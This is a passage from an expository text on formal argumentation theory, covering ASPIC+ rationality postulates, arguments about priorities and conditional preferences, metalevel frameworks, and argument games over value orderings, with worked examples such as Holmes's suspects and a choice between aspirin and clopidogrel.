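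In an early version of ASPIC, the argument that John has a wife and the argument that he has none defeat each other. But no argument attacks the subarguments that he is married and that he is a bachelor, because these conclusions are not formally contradictory. The grounded extension therefore contains both. Caminada and Amgoud propose three *rationality postulates* to rule out such results:

- *Closure*: if the accepted conclusions meet the conditions of a strict rule, they include its conclusion.
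- *Direct consistency*: no two accepted conclusions contradict each other.
- *Indirect consistency*: the accepted conclusions stay free of contradiction when we add everything that follows from them by strict rules.

John's case meets only direct consistency. The first repair adds the *transpositions* of every strict rule. For example, "if he is married, he has a wife" yields "if he has no wife, he is not married". The argument that John is a bachelor now extends to an argument that he is not married, and the argument that he is married extends to one that he is not a bachelor, so grounded semantics no longer accepts either claim.

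This is not enough for preferred semantics, because "married" and "bachelor" can still defend each other. For example, "bachelor" attacks the argument that John is not a bachelor because he is married and therefore has a wife. The second repair therefore bars attacks on the conclusions of strict rules. Anyone who rejects the conclusion that John is not a bachelor must instead attack the claim that he is married. This leaves two preferred extensions, one in which he is married and one in which he is a bachelor.

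Prakken and Sartor's system handles the John example correctly, but Caminada and Amgoud show that it can fail when a contradiction needs two defeasible conclusions at once. In a concrete version of their example, a car has exactly one free seat. Ann and Bob each said they would ride in it, so presumably each will. A strict rule says that if both ride, the car does not have exactly one free seat. The system accepts that Ann will ride, that Bob will ride and that there is exactly one free seat. Transposition again supplies the missing arguments, because it adds the rule that if Ann rides and there is exactly one free seat, Bob does not ride, and vice versa.

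Poorly chosen preferences can undo this repair. If shorter arguments outrank longer ones, "Ann rides, so Bob does not" fails as an attack on "Bob rides" because it is one step longer. The reverse attack fails for the same reason, so the accepted conclusions again put both friends in the car. Modgil and Prakken exclude such rankings by requiring the ordering to be *reasonable*. A strict step must not by itself make an argument weaker or stronger, and an argument that uses only axioms and strict rules must outrank every fallible one. There must also be no finite group of arguments in which each member outranks an argument that combines all the others by strict rules.

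Modgil and Prakken prove that all three postulates hold under Dung's four main semantics if the ordering is reasonable. They also assume that the strict rules include their transpositions (or meet a similar condition), that the axioms are consistent, and that no one-way conflict targets an axiom or the conclusion of a strict rule. The last-link and weakest-link principles both give reasonable orderings, whether the comparison is elitist or democratic.

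### Arguments that conclude priorities

The ranking of rules is still an input in this version of ASPIC+. Modgil and Prakken had already shown in 2010, in *Reasoning about Preferences in Structured Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, how to derive it inside the system. In their approach, arguments can conclude that one rule ranks above another, and these arguments attack attacks, as in extended argumentation frameworks. The ship example is easy to represent this way, with the arguments from the UCC and the SMA on the first level, those from *Lex Posterior* and *Lex Superior* on the second, and the argument that ranks the two principles on the third.

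They make two changes to extended frameworks. First, several arguments can jointly attack an attack. One person may argue that the clerk's search is worse evidence than the neighbour's testimony, and another that the search counts for less than the UCC. Under the elitist weakest-link principle, these two points together make the argument for perfection the stronger one, but neither is enough alone.

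Second, they drop the requirement that arguments for contrary preferences attack each other. Strict rules for orderings do this work instead: if y ranks above x and z above y, then z ranks above x, and if y ranks above x then x does not rank above y. Their worked example shows how these rules deal with a cycle. Put in terms of the ship, it has three arguments about priority:

- p: the UCC ranks above the SMA.
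- q: a third law ranks above the UCC.
- r: the SMA ranks above the third law.

A further argument ranks the rule behind p above the rule behind q, and another makes the rules behind q and r equal. The dispute then goes as follows:

1. Together, q and r imply that the SMA ranks above the UCC, so they yield an argument against p. This attack fails because q's rule ranks below p's.
2. Together, p and q imply that the SMA does not rank above the third law, which attacks r. Together, p and r imply that the third law does not rank above the UCC, which attacks q. Nothing stops either attack.
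3. No extension can therefore contain both q and r, so no extension supports ranking the SMA above the UCC. Every extension contains p, and the interest is perfected.

In an ordinary extended framework, preference arguments that form a cycle can all belong to one extension unless an audience argument excludes them. Here the strict rules for orderings exclude them, so people can argue about two laws at a time without ending up with a circular ranking. The same rules would prevent circular rankings of values.

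Modgil and Prakken prove closure for these frameworks without further conditions, but consistency has three requirements. First, the strict rules and axioms must meet much the same conditions as before. Second, arguments for contrary preferences must have contradictory conclusions, if necessary after some strict steps. Third, if a set of arguments ranks an attacker below the argument it attacks, the set must also rank a weakest part of the attacker below the point of attack. Modgil and Prakken show that the last-link principle meets the second and third requirements once the strict rules for orderings are in place.

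They leave the weakest-link principle for future work, although their example of a joint attack relies on it. The results also cover only hierarchical frameworks, in which preferences always come from the level above. The results therefore don't cover Brewka's two rules that each give precedence to the other.

### Preferences with conditions

*Lex Posterior* ranks two laws only if one is newer, so it expresses a conditional preference. Dung and colleagues study such preferences in an example where Sherlock Holmes investigates a killing. One of three people killed a big man, but one of them is a small child who could not have done it. Holmes presumes that each of the other two is innocent. If only one of them has a motive, he gives more weight to the presumption that the other is innocent. People normally have no motive to kill, but the first suspect has one because the suspect benefits from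 the death.

The argument "The first suspect and the child are innocent, so the second is guilty" attacks the presumption that the second suspect is innocent. The preference argument attacks this attack, so the second suspect goes free and the first does not. If Holmes learns that the second suspect also benefits, the preference's condition no longer holds, so the preference argument fails and the two suspects are tied.

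Dung and colleagues treat each direct rebuttal or undercut as an argument in its own right. The result is an ordinary argumentation framework with Dung's original semantics, without reinstatement sets. It remains to decide which rebuttals a preference argument should attack, and they propose five requirements:

- *Effective rebuttal*: if two conflicting arguments use one defeasible rule each, a preference argument cancels the attack exactly when it ranks the attacker's rule lower.
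- *Context independence*: whether it cancels an attack depends only on the three arguments involved.
- *Attack monotonicity*: if it cancels an attack, it also cancels the attack when the attacker is weaker or the target stronger. For example, the attacker becomes weaker if Holmes merely presumes that the child is innocent.
- *Link orientation*: weakening parts of the target that the attacker does not dispute makes no difference to whether the attack is cancelled.
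- *Inconsistency resolution*: every inconsistent set of arguments gives rise to at least one attack that no preference argument cancels.

If any policies meet all five, exactly one of them cancels the fewest attacks, and Dung and colleagues take it as the intended meaning of the preferences. But sometimes no policy meets all five. In one of their examples, the only rebuttal runs from an argument with a lower-ranked rule to one with a higher-ranked rule. Effective rebuttal requires the preference to cancel that attack, and the reasoner then accepts inconsistent conclusions.

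They show that a version of the last-link comparison meets all five requirements under two conditions. First, the strict rules must yield an argument against each member of any minimal inconsistent set, much as transposition does. Second, it must be possible to arrange the defeasible rules in ranks so that no preference depends on the rules it compares. In Holmes's case, the rules about motives come before the presumptions of innocence.

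### A preference relation for every set

Bernreiter represents conditional preferences without modelling the internal structure of arguments. A *conditional preference-based framework* assigns a preference relation to every set of arguments. To test whether a set is an extension, one applies that set's preferences to the attacks and then checks the set against Dung's definitions.

Another version of the Holmes case shows how this differs from attacks on attacks. Argument c1 is that the first suspect is guilty, c2 is that the second is, and the two attack each other. Argument m is that only the first has a motive, and argument a is that only the first has an alibi. In a set that contains m but not a, c1 is preferred to c2, while c2 is preferred to c1 in any set that contains a. Nothing attacks m or a, and the alibi outweighs the motive, so the only preferred extension is {m, a, c2}.

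In an extended framework, m would attack c2's attack on c1, and a would attack c1's attack on c2. Since m and a express contrary preferences, they would have to attack each other, and Holmes could not accept both. An argument that alibis matter more than motives would not help, because a would then defeat m and Holmes would have to reject the motive. Bernreiter suggests adding a separate argument that the suspect has both. Structured frameworks offer another solution. In them, the motive is a subargument of the argument that ranks c1 above c2, so Holmes can keep the motive and reject only the preference based on it.

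The two frameworks also differ if we leave out the alibi. In Bernreiter's framework, {c2} is admissible because without m the set contains no reason to rank c1 higher. In the extended framework, {c2} is not admissible, because m counts against c2 even when the set doesn't contain m. Bernreiter's framework violates the fundamental lemma, because {c2} defends m, which has no attackers, but {c2, m} is not admissible.

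| | Attacks on attacks | A preference relation for each set |
|---|---|---|
| When a preference takes effect | unless someone defeats the argument for it | only if the set meets its conditions |
| Fundamental lemma | holds | can fail |
| Grounded extensions | one | one, several or none |
| Treatment of a weaker argument's attack | removal | removal, reversal or a mixed rule |

Bernreiter considers the failure of the lemma necessary for flexible conditional preferences, since admissibility alone does not oblige anyone to accept that the suspect has a motive. That is reasonable for a weak requirement like admissibility but less so for a final verdict, which depends on how preferred extensions are defined. If a preferred extension is any largest admissible set, {m, c1} also qualifies in the full case, and Holmes can convict the first suspect by leaving out an alibi that nobody disputes. Bernreiter's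 other definition selects the largest admissible sets under each set's own preferences, which excludes {m, c1} but allows one preferred extension to contain another. With this definition, the framework can also reproduce objective and subjective acceptability in value-based frameworks by adding an argument for each audience.

Bernreiter also tests six principles about what preferences should do. If every attack by a weaker argument on a stronger one is removed, none of Dung's four main semantics satisfies any of the principles. The best results come from removing such an attack only when the stronger argument attacks back. Under complete and stable semantics, no extension then contains both an argument and its attacker, and new preferences can exclude extensions but not create them. The number of extensions therefore cannot grow, and every remaining extension contains an earlier one.

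The principle that still fails requires sceptically justified arguments to remain so when preferences are added. Suppose Trevor ranks the plane above the train before he decides, and again whenever he settles on the train. The only complete extension then contains the argument for the plane. If he also ranks the train higher once he settles on the plane, no complete extension is left, because either choice gives him a reason to reverse it.

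### Preferences that are missing

A reasoner may also know only part of a ranking. In *Resolutions in Structured Argumentation*, Modgil and Prakken study the effect of adding preferences. Some conflicts can never be settled this way. For example, two laws judged to have equal status stay tied as long as that judgement is kept. In frameworks where each argument has finitely many attackers, every argument in the grounded extension stays there as preferences are added, but arguments that are sceptically justified under preferred or stable semantics can lose that status.

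More recently, *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* deals with ASPIC+ with incomplete preferences and does not require them to form a preorder. *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025) deals with uncertainty about the rules and premises themselves.

*On the Existence of an Inverse Solution for Preference-Based Reductions in Argumentation* (2026) works backwards from a labelling of the arguments as accepted, rejected or undecided to the rankings that would produce it. A labelling cannot determine every comparison. If a attacks b, c attacks d and there are no other attacks, the labelling does not show how a ranks against c. Similarly, if a judge decides a shipping case and an unrelated tax case, the two verdicts do not show which of the winning arguments the judge considered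 stronger.

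## Frameworks whose arguments are about other arguments

So far, letting people argue about rankings has required changing Dung's definitions. Extended frameworks add reinstatement sets, and Bernreiter's frameworks add a preference relation for every set of arguments. Modgil and Bench-Capon keep Dung's definitions and change what the arguments are about. In a *metalevel argumentation framework*, every argument makes a claim about the arguments, attacks or rankings of another framework, and these claims attack one another in the ordinary way.

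### Translating an ordinary framework

The metalevel version of an ordinary framework contains three kinds of argument:

- for each argument x, the claim "x is justified";
- for each argument x, the claim "x is rejected";
- for each attack by y on x, the claim "y defeats x".

Three constraints determine which claims attack which:

1. "y defeats x" attacks "x is justified".
2. "y is rejected" attacks "y defeats x", because a rejected argument defeats nothing.
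3. "x is justified" attacks "x is rejected".

Formally, a metalevel framework has five parts: the arguments, the attacks, a language for the claims, a function that assigns claims to arguments, and the constraints.

Take Trevor's argument a for the plane and Katie's argument b for the train, which attack each other. Their framework becomes six claims in a single ring, in which each claim attacks the next and the last attacks the first:

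1. a is justified.
2. a is rejected.
3. a defeats b.
4. b is justified.
5. b is rejected.
6. b defeats a.

A ring with an even number of arguments has two preferred extensions, each containing alternate arguments around the ring. One contains "a is justified", "a defeats b" and "b is rejected", and the other contains "b is justified", "b defeats a" and "a is rejected". The grounded extension is empty. These three extensions match the original extensions {a}, {b} and ∅.

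Modgil and Bench-Capon prove that, under complete, grounded, preferred and stable semantics, "x is justified" is sceptically justified in the metalevel framework exactly when x is sceptically justified in the original one, and that the same holds for credulous justification. Their proof uses admissible sets, but a proof using labellings is shorter. The only attacker of "y defeats x" is "y is rejected", whose only attacker is "y is justified". In a complete labelling, "y defeats x" therefore has the same label as "y is justified". So the attackers of "x is justified" have the same labels as the attackers of x in the original framework, and the complete labellings of the two frameworks match one for one. The grounded, preferred and stable extensions also match, because they are all complete extensions and the same criteria define them in both frameworks.

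Unlike an ordinary extension, a metalevel extension also shows whether an excluded argument is out or undecided. In the four-argument graph about the trip, c belonged to neither {a, d} nor the empty set, but it was out for the first and undecided for the second. The metalevel extension for {a, d} contains "c is rejected", while the one for the empty set contains no claim about c.

Joint attacks need only a small change. If x and y attack z only together, the metalevel framework contains the claim "x and y defeat z", which "x is rejected" and "y is rejected" each attack.

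### Rankings and audiences as arguments

Suppose Trevor ranks a strictly above b. In the metalevel framework this ranking is another argument, "a ranks above b", which attacks "b defeats a". Nothing attacks the ranking, so "b defeats a" is out, and following the remaining attacks gives a single extension: "a ranks above b", "a is justified", "a defeats b" and "b is rejected". A preference-based framework deletes the failed attack before the graph is evaluated, whereas the metalevel framework keeps "b defeats a" in the graph and includes the reason for rejecting it in the extension. Trevor's ranking is still not open to debate, because a single preference relation never contradicts itself and the translation includes no other arguments against it.

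Value-based frameworks bring in possible disagreement, and they need four more constraints:

- "x's value ranks above y's" attacks "y defeats x".
- Opposite claims about how the values of two arguments rank attack each other.
- An audience attacks every claim that ranks two values the other way round from its own ordering.
- Audiences with different orderings attack each other.

Modgil and Bench-Capon illustrate the constraints with two arguments, which we can fill in using the restaurant example. Argument a is that the restaurant is very expensive, and it serves v1, saving money. Argument b is that the diner should go there because the food is good, and it serves v2, good food. Argument a attacks b, but b does not attack a. The first audience ranks v1 above v2, and the second ranks v2 above v1. The full translation has nine arguments and two preferred extensions.

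| Metalevel argument | What it attacks | First extension | Second extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| first audience | second audience; "v2 > v1" | yes | no |
| second audience | first audience; "v1 > v2" | no | yes |
| v1 > v2 | "v2 > v1" | yes | no |
| v2 > v1 | "v1 > v2"; "a defeats b" | no | yes |
| a is justified | "a is rejected" | yes | yes |
| a is rejected | "a defeats b" | no | no |
| a defeats b | "b is justified" | yes | no |
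| b is justified | "b is rejected" | no | yes |
| b is rejected | nothing | yes | no |

In the first extension, the expense is a good enough reason to stay at home. In the second, the diner accepts that the restaurant is expensive and goes anyway. Both extensions contain "a is justified", so a is objectively acceptable, while b is only subjectively acceptable. As in the three-level encoding of extended frameworks, objective and subjective acceptability always coincide with sceptical and credulous justification, respectively, under preferred semantics.

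Because an audience is now an argument, other arguments can attack it. Suppose someone argues (call this argument h) that the diner puts money first only out of a habit from poorer days. If h attacks the first audience and nothing attacks h, the only preferred extension consists of h, the second audience, "v2 > v1", "a is justified" and "b is justified".

Argument h gives no reason for putting good food first. It supports the second audience only by eliminating the first, which works because there are just two. If someone also refutes the second audience, "v1 > v2" and "v2 > v1" still attack each other, but no audience is left to decide between them, so whether to go is undecided again. With three values there are six possible audiences, and a successful attack on one leaves five. To settle a dispute about an ordering, people therefore need either a positive case for one ordering or an argument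 against each of its rivals.

### Rewriting attacks on attacks

Modgil and Bench-Capon had used a simpler translation in 2008 to turn extended frameworks into ordinary ones. It keeps the original arguments and replaces each attack by x on y with a chain in which x attacks "x is not acceptable", which attacks "x defeats y", which attacks y. An argument that attacked x's attack on y now attacks "x defeats y".

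The five arguments of the weather dispute become thirteen. There are four attacks between arguments, so the rewriting adds four claims of the form "x defeats y". It also adds "x is not acceptable" for a, b, c and d, but not for e, which attacks no argument. One can then work out the outcome with Dung's ordinary definitions:

1. Nothing attacks e, so e is in and "c defeats d" is out.
2. That claim was the only attacker of d, so d is in. "a defeats b" is then out, because d attacks it.
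3. That claim was the only attacker of b, so b is in.
4. "d defeats c" is in, so c is out. That leaves "b defeats a" without an accepted attacker, so it is in and a is out.

The accepted original arguments are e, d and b, as before, but finding them no longer requires constructing a reinstatement set. Modgil and Bench-Capon prove that this rewriting preserves sceptical and credulous justification under preferred semantics for hierarchical frameworks, where preference arguments always come from the level above.

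Their later metalevel translation represents the same dispute with seventeen arguments. These are the "justified" and "rejected" claims for all five original arguments, the four claims about defeats, and three more claims for the attacks on attacks, such as "e defeats c's defeat of d". "e is rejected" attacks this last claim, which attacks "c defeats d". The extra steps do not change the result, because they again come in pairs that cancel out. The theorem for this version also covers complete, grounded and stable semantics, provided the hierarchy has finitely many levels.

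The longer version also makes it easy to attack an attack on an attack. The argument that the BBC has a new forecasting model can attack "e defeats c's defeat of d" directly, and someone who makes this argument can still accept e. Modgil and Bench-Capon compare this with the recursive frameworks of Baroni and colleagues, who also translate their frameworks into ordinary ones. The two translations look different mainly because Baroni and colleagues leave out the "rejected" claims.

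### An argument that protects itself

The translation can give a different answer if the framework isn't hierarchical. Modgil and Bench-Capon's counterexample has just two arguments, a and b, where a attacks b and b attacks that very attack. A club can supply the content:

- a: the club's constitution forbids the committee to raise fees without a vote.
- b: the committee's notice raises the fees without a vote, and it takes precedence over the constitution because it says so.

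In the extended framework, {a, b} is conflict-free because b cancels a's attack on b. It is the only preferred extension, so both arguments are sceptically justified. But the metalevel framework has two preferred extensions:

- "a is justified", "a defeats b" and "b is rejected";
- "a is justified", "b is justified" and "b defeats a's defeat of b".

Now b is only credulously justified.

The two frameworks disagree because only the metalevel framework treats attacks as arguments. The extensions of an extended framework contain arguments but not attacks, so {a} is a proper subset of {a, b} and can't be a preferred extension. In the metalevel framework, the defeat of b is an argument that can belong to an extension. It helps defend itself by defeating b, which could otherwise cancel it. The extension that contains this defeat is not a subset of the other one, so both are maximal.

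Modgil and Bench-Capon think there is some justification for treating attacks as second-class, because an attack cannot exist without the arguments it connects, while the arguments can exist without the attack. This doesn't seem a good enough reason to accept the notice. An attack that cannot exist without a and b may still succeed whether or not b allows it. Only the notice itself supports giving it precedence, so a cautious reader should leave its validity open. The recursive frameworks of Baroni and colleagues, whose extensions contain attacks as well as arguments, also leave it open.

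The disagreement in this example concerns only preferred semantics. Under the definitions for extended frameworks, {a} and {a, b} are both stable, and they match the two metalevel extensions.

The metalevel translation also gives a better result in the trial where Gina and Hugo vouch for each other. In an extended framework, the grounded extension included the argument that the accused is guilty. In the translated graph, "Mary's argument defeats Gina's" can be in only if Hugo's argument is out, and "Ned's argument defeats Hugo's" can be in only if Gina's is out. Both claims therefore stay undecided under grounded semantics, and so does the argument that the accused is guilty.

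Modgil and Bench-Capon consider the restriction to hierarchical frameworks too strict. They suggest that the correspondence should hold whenever no attack in the metalevel framework directly or indirectly defends itself. As stated, that condition is also too strict, because an ordinary mutual attack becomes a ring of six metalevel arguments in which "a defeats b" indirectly defends itself. The weather dispute contains two such rings, yet it translates correctly. A better condition would have to single out rings that pass through an attack on an attack.

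### Aspirin or clopidogrel

A metalevel framework takes in claims without checking how anyone derived them, so it can combine arguments from different logics. Modgil and Bench-Capon show this with a doctor choosing a drug to prevent blood clots:

- a: give aspirin.
- c: give clopidogrel.
- p: clopidogrel is prohibitively expensive.

Arguments a and c attack each other because they are alternative ways to reach the same treatment goal. Argument p attacks c. Both a and c promote health, and p promotes keeping costs down.

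The material comes from three sources. A logic of beliefs, desires and intentions produces the arguments about treatment, by linking the patient's condition to an action, the result, the goal and a value. A second theory, in first-order logic, lists which value each argument promotes and contains an audience that ranks health above cost. A third describes the results of clinical trials and yields an argument that clopidogrel prevents clots better than aspirin. None of these theories needs to be able to express what is in the others. The metalevel framework uses only their results, such as "c ranks above a", and settles the case as follows:

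1. The audience attacks "cost ranks above health". This leaves "health ranks above cost" standing, and it attacks "p defeats c".
2. The trial result, "c ranks above a", attacks "a defeats c".
3. No accepted claim now attacks "c is justified", so it is in. "c defeats a" is in too, and a is rejected.

The doctor prescribes clopidogrel while accepting that it is expensive. Both kinds of ranking were needed. Ranking values doesn't settle the choice between two drugs that both promote health, as with the two stranded climbers, and a trial comparing the drugs' effects does not show whether a better effect is worth the money. If the audience ranked cost above health, "p defeats c" would succeed and the doctor would prescribe aspirin.

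Combined rankings can conflict. Suppose a health economist ranks p strictly above c because the price is certain and the benefit to this patient is not, while the audience still ranks c's value above p's. Modgil and Bench-Capon add a constraint that makes two such claims attack each other, which here produces two preferred extensions, one for each drug. The framework has no general rule about whether certainty or importance should count for more, so someone has to supply an argument about that too.

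### Logics that refer to arguments

The idea that arguing requires statements about arguments is older than metalevel frameworks. Wooldridge, McBurney and Parsons (2005), in *On the Meta-Logic of Arguments*, point to courtrooms, where an advocate objects to an opponent's argument, a judge rules it inadmissible, and a supreme court may later consider arguments about the judge's arguments. They formalise this with a series of logical languages, each of which can refer only to sentences of the languages below it. Their version has three tiers:

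- The lowest contains facts and rules about the case, but no arguments.
- The middle one defines an argument as a conclusion together with a consistent set of statements from which it follows, with no statement to spare. It also defines attacks and records values.
- The top one contains statements about how people establish arguments, for example whether an argument needs the full resources of classical logic or only the stricter methods of intuitionistic logic, which does not let a reasoner infer p from "not not-p".

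No language in the series can refer to its own sentences, which prevents paradoxes such as "this sentence is false". The committee's notice can't be expressed as it stands either, because b includes a claim about its own precedence. One would have to split b into an argument for the higher fees and a separate, higher-level argument that the notice takes precedence. This would make the dispute clearer, because members could attack the claim to precedence without discussing the fees.

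This metalogic and metalevel frameworks complement each other. Wooldridge and colleagues define what makes something an argument or an attack, which is already given in a metalevel framework. But Modgil and Bench-Capon point out that such logics do not use argumentation frameworks to evaluate arguments about arguments. They suggest using the logics to construct the claims and Dung's semantics to decide which to accept.

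Guido Boella, Leendert van der Torre and others developed a similar approach called *meta-argumentation*. In *A Logic of Abstract Argumentation*, Boella, Hulstijn and van der Torre introduced a logic with connectives for attack and defence, and used it to reason about arguments in meta-argumentation. In *On the Acceptability of Meta-Arguments*, Boella, van der Torre and Villata (2009) generated meta-arguments from atomic arguments, evaluated them with Dung's semantics, and used the method to represent the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of arguments. In an example of Toulmin's scheme from Wooldridge and colleagues, the claim is that John is old, the data are that he is 78, the warrant is that anyone over 70 is old, and demographic figures support the warrant.

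Toulmin's scheme requires a relation of support, which Dung's frameworks lack. In *Support in abstract argumentation*, Boella, Gabbay and colleagues add meta-arguments for support to repair an earlier theory that lost Dung's notion of admissibility. They take no position on whether a support relation is useful. Modgil and Bench-Capon propose a simple treatment for their own frameworks, in which "x is rejected" attacks "y is justified" whenever x supports y. This treatment works when y depends on x, as when the claim that John is old loses its basis because he turns out to be 58. It does not work for independent support, since a second witness may still be right after a court has rejected the first.

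### Arguing about which values are at stake

In all the value-based systems so far, whoever builds the framework chooses which value each argument promotes. Verheij (2013), in *Arguments About Values*, makes that choice open to argument too, using a language called DefLog. DefLog has two connectives, a conditional → for support and a negation × for defeat, and its sentences can be nested. If w is a witness's testimony that Peter shot George and p is the claim that he did, then w → p means that the testimony supports the claim. If n is the claim that the witness is untrustworthy, then n → ×(w → p) undercuts the step from w to p.

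Verheij translates a value-based framework in three steps. In his example, argument a attacks b, and b attacks c. Argument a promotes the value red, while b and c promote blue.

1. Each attack becomes a sentence: a → ×b and b → ×c.
2. Each argument supports its value: a → red, b → blue and c → blue.
3. A preference attacks an attack: (blue > red) → ×(a → ×b).

If we assume only the three arguments, then a and c are justified and b is defeated. If we also assume that blue ranks above red, then a no longer defeats b, so a and b are justified and c is defeated. Both results match those of the original framework. Verheij expects that a general correspondence can be proved, but does not prove one.

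Because "a promotes red" is now a sentence, people can give reasons for and against it. Verheij's example is the Dutch debate about letting homeowners deduct mortgage interest from tax. A laissez-faire liberal could say the policy demotes a free housing market, because it inflates prices. A member of the VVD, a liberal party that long defended the deduction, could say it promotes low taxes for people with high incomes.

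The way preferences work here has two problems. First, Verheij represents the VVD's preference for low taxes as an attack on the claim that the deduction demotes a free market. But caring more about taxes is a reason to think that the rise in house prices matters less, not to deny that the deduction causes it. Second, step 3 does not mention the sentences from step 2, so the preference for blue over red would still cancel a's attack on b even if someone showed that a does not promote red. A fuller translation would have to make the effect of a preference depend on the claims about which values the arguments promote.

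### Metalevel arguments with premises

Modgil and Bench-Capon's metalevel arguments have claims but no internal structure, so a framework can contain "a defeats b" without showing why a attacks b. In *Instantiating Metalevel Argumentation Frameworks*, Young, Kokciyan and colleagues (2018) build these arguments from premises and defeasible rules, using a simplified version of ASPIC+. Their language can refer to whole arguments, unlike the one used in the earlier combination of ASPIC+ with extended frameworks. A doctor can therefore prefer an argument because it follows guidelines that fit the patient better, without ranking the individual rules inside it.

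Two of their rules are that x presumably attacks y if the conclusion of x excludes the conclusion of y, and that x presumably does not attack y otherwise. People can use these rules to argue about whether an attack exists. One conclusion can exclude another without logically contradicting it. For example, a doctor may be unable to give two drugs together because of their cost or side effects.

In their example, Eric is 52, overweight and has high blood pressure. His doctor has to choose between a low and a high dose of a drug, and prefers the low dose because the guidelines recommending it fit Eric's profile better. Eric says that changing his lifestyle will lower his blood pressure, so he needs no drug. The doctor agrees about the lifestyle changes but denies that they make the low dose unnecessary. The translated dispute has two stable extensions:

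- On the doctor's view, Eric should change his lifestyle and take the low dose.
- On Eric's view, he should change his lifestyle and not take the low dose.

Neither extension accepts the argument for the high dose. Eric and the doctor accept each other's arguments for the lifestyle changes and for preferring the lower dose, and disagree only about whether one treatment excludes the other. A value-based framework would misrepresent the doctor's position as an attack that fails because the drug serves a more important value.

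Young and colleagues also represent critical questions. Many everyday arguments follow an *argument scheme*, a standard pattern that comes with a list of these questions. In the scheme for treatments, a doctor should recommend a treatment if, given the facts about the patient, it promotes a goal worth achieving. In the scheme for expert opinion, the premise is that an expert says something and the conclusion is that it is true. One critical question is whether the expert really said it. For example, Eric's doctor has written "TIA", for a mini-stroke, in his medical report, but Eric thinks it might say "TIN", a kidney inflammation. He is only asking the doctor to back up a premise, and has no argument that he didn't have a mini-stroke.

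In the framework, Eric's question attacks the argument for the drug because it challenges one of that argument's premises. If the doctor replies that the letters are "TIA" written in a hurry, the reply attacks the question and so defends the argument. Until then, the argument for the drug is not justified, although nobody has contradicted it. This captures how a question can shift the burden of proof, but it also makes arguments very easy to block, because someone could question every premise, and then every premise of every answer. Preventing this would require a rule about when a question deserves an answer.

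Young and colleagues could use a ranking of metalevel arguments to decide between Eric and his doctor. That ranking could also be disputed, which would require another framework about the metalevel framework. They leave it to future work whether anyone needs this complication.

### What the larger graph buys

The main benefit of translation is that people can reuse what they already know about Dung's frameworks. Programs that compute labellings for ordinary graphs also work on the translated graph, and their output shows which original arguments are justified. Dispute games for ordinary frameworks work on the translated graph too, and general theorems hold for it. For example, every preferred extension of the translated graph contains its grounded extension, a property that extended frameworks don't always have. But these results apply to the original framework only if a correspondence theorem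 covers the case, and no such theorem covers the committee's notice.

Translating a framework with n arguments and m attacks to the metalevel produces one with 2n + m arguments and n + 2m attacks, so 20 arguments with 60 attacks become 100 arguments with 140 attacks. This makes the graph much harder to read, but it adds less difficulty for a computer than the increase in size suggests. Once a program has chosen labels for the "justified" claims, the labels of the "rejected" and "defeats" claims follow, so the additional arguments give it no new choices to search through. Dvořák and colleagues' result about stable extensions showed that some growth is unavoidable for extended frameworks.

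Values add more claims to the later translation, each comparing the values of two particular arguments. Ten arguments that serve five values, two for each value, give 80 such claims, whereas the 2008 version needs only 20. Leaving out pairs of arguments that don't attack each other can reduce the number. The later translation also lets people rank life above property for one pair of arguments and below it for another, unless they accept an audience that rules this out.

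Including every possible audience is as impractical here as in the three-level encoding, but someone interested in a single argument can start with that argument and add only the claims relevant to it.

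## Disputes that produce a value ordering

Trevor may not know how he ranks speed and comfort until someone argues with him about a particular trip. The frameworks described so far can represent his ranking and the reasons for and against it, but only after someone supplies the ranking. Searle's view that preferences typically result from practical reasoning led several researchers to look for rules of debate that let people arrive at a value ordering they didn't have at the start.

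### How an argument game works

An *argument game* is a debate between a proponent, who puts forward an argument and must defend it, and an opponent, who attacks it. The rules determine which arguments each player may still use, and a player with no legal move loses. The argument passes the test if the proponent has a winning strategy, meaning she can win whatever the opponent plays.

The games discussed here build on *two-party immediate response* games, in which a player normally has to answer the argument just played. Gerard Vreeswijk and Henry Prakken introduced them, and Dunne and Bench-Capon refined them. Modgil and Bench-Capon describe three moves:

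- *Counter*: either player plays an argument that attacks the last one played.
- *Back up*: the opponent goes back to an earlier argument of the proponent's and attacks it in a new way.
- *Retract*: the proponent starts her defence again, without the lines of defence that have already failed.

If some preferred extension contains the proponent's argument, she never needs to retract unless she makes a mistake.

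Neither player may use two arguments if one attacks the other. If the proponent only has to show that her argument belongs to at least one preferred extension, the opponent also may not play anything that her arguments already attack. If she has to show that it belongs to every preferred extension, he may play such arguments, because he only needs to show that nobody is compelled to agree with her. In that case, she may not play anything that his arguments attack.

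The first version of the game always gives the right answer. The second does so if every preferred extension is stable, as in the insulin case. But Bench-Capon and colleagues point out that these games can be very long. For some frameworks, the number of moves needed to show that no preferred extension contains a given argument grows exponentially with the number of arguments.

### An unnecessary commitment

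In the insulin case, p1 attacks l, p2 attacks p1 and l attacks p2, where l promotes life and the other two promote property. If we ignore the values, the proponent of l loses at once, which is the correct result for the graph without them. The opponent plays p1, and the proponent can't reply with p2 because l attacks it.

In 2002 Bench-Capon adapted the game to values by adding a move. A player who has no counterargument can claim that the value of the argument under attack ranks above the value of the attacking argument, as long as this doesn't contradict an earlier claim. The proponent of l can now win by answering p1 with the claim that life ranks above property.

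Modgil and Bench-Capon object that she should not have had to rank the values, because l is acceptable under either ordering. Changing the rules so that she can still use p2 does not help, because she would have to declare that l does not defeat p2, which commits her to ranking property above life. Either way, she has to commit to an ordering that her argument doesn't need, and someone who reads the record of the game would think that l depended on it.

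The same rules work less well for p1. The opponent plays p2, and ranking the values does not help the proponent because p1 and p2 both promote property. She would need l to defeat p2, but p1 attacks l, so she is not allowed to use it. She therefore loses, although an audience that puts life first accepts p1.

### Winning with the opponent's ranking

Modgil and Bench-Capon avoid both problems by playing the ordinary game on their 2008 translation of the framework. There, "life > property" attacks "p1 defeats l", "property > life" attacks "l defeats p2", and the two preference arguments attack each other. The game for l then goes as follows:

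| Round | Proponent | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | l | "p1 defeats l" |
| 2 | "life > property" | "property > life" |
| 3 | retracts "life > property" and plays "p1 is not acceptable" | p1 |
| 4 | "p2 defeats p1" | "p2 is not acceptable" |
| 5 | p2 | no legal move |

In round 2 the opponent has to play "property > life", because nothing else attacks the proponent's claim. She then drops the claim and defends l with p2 instead. To attack p2 he would need "l defeats p2", but his own "property > life" attacks that. He can't take back "property > life", because he would then have no answer to her first defence. She wins without ranking the two values, and only the opponent's ranking remains in the game.

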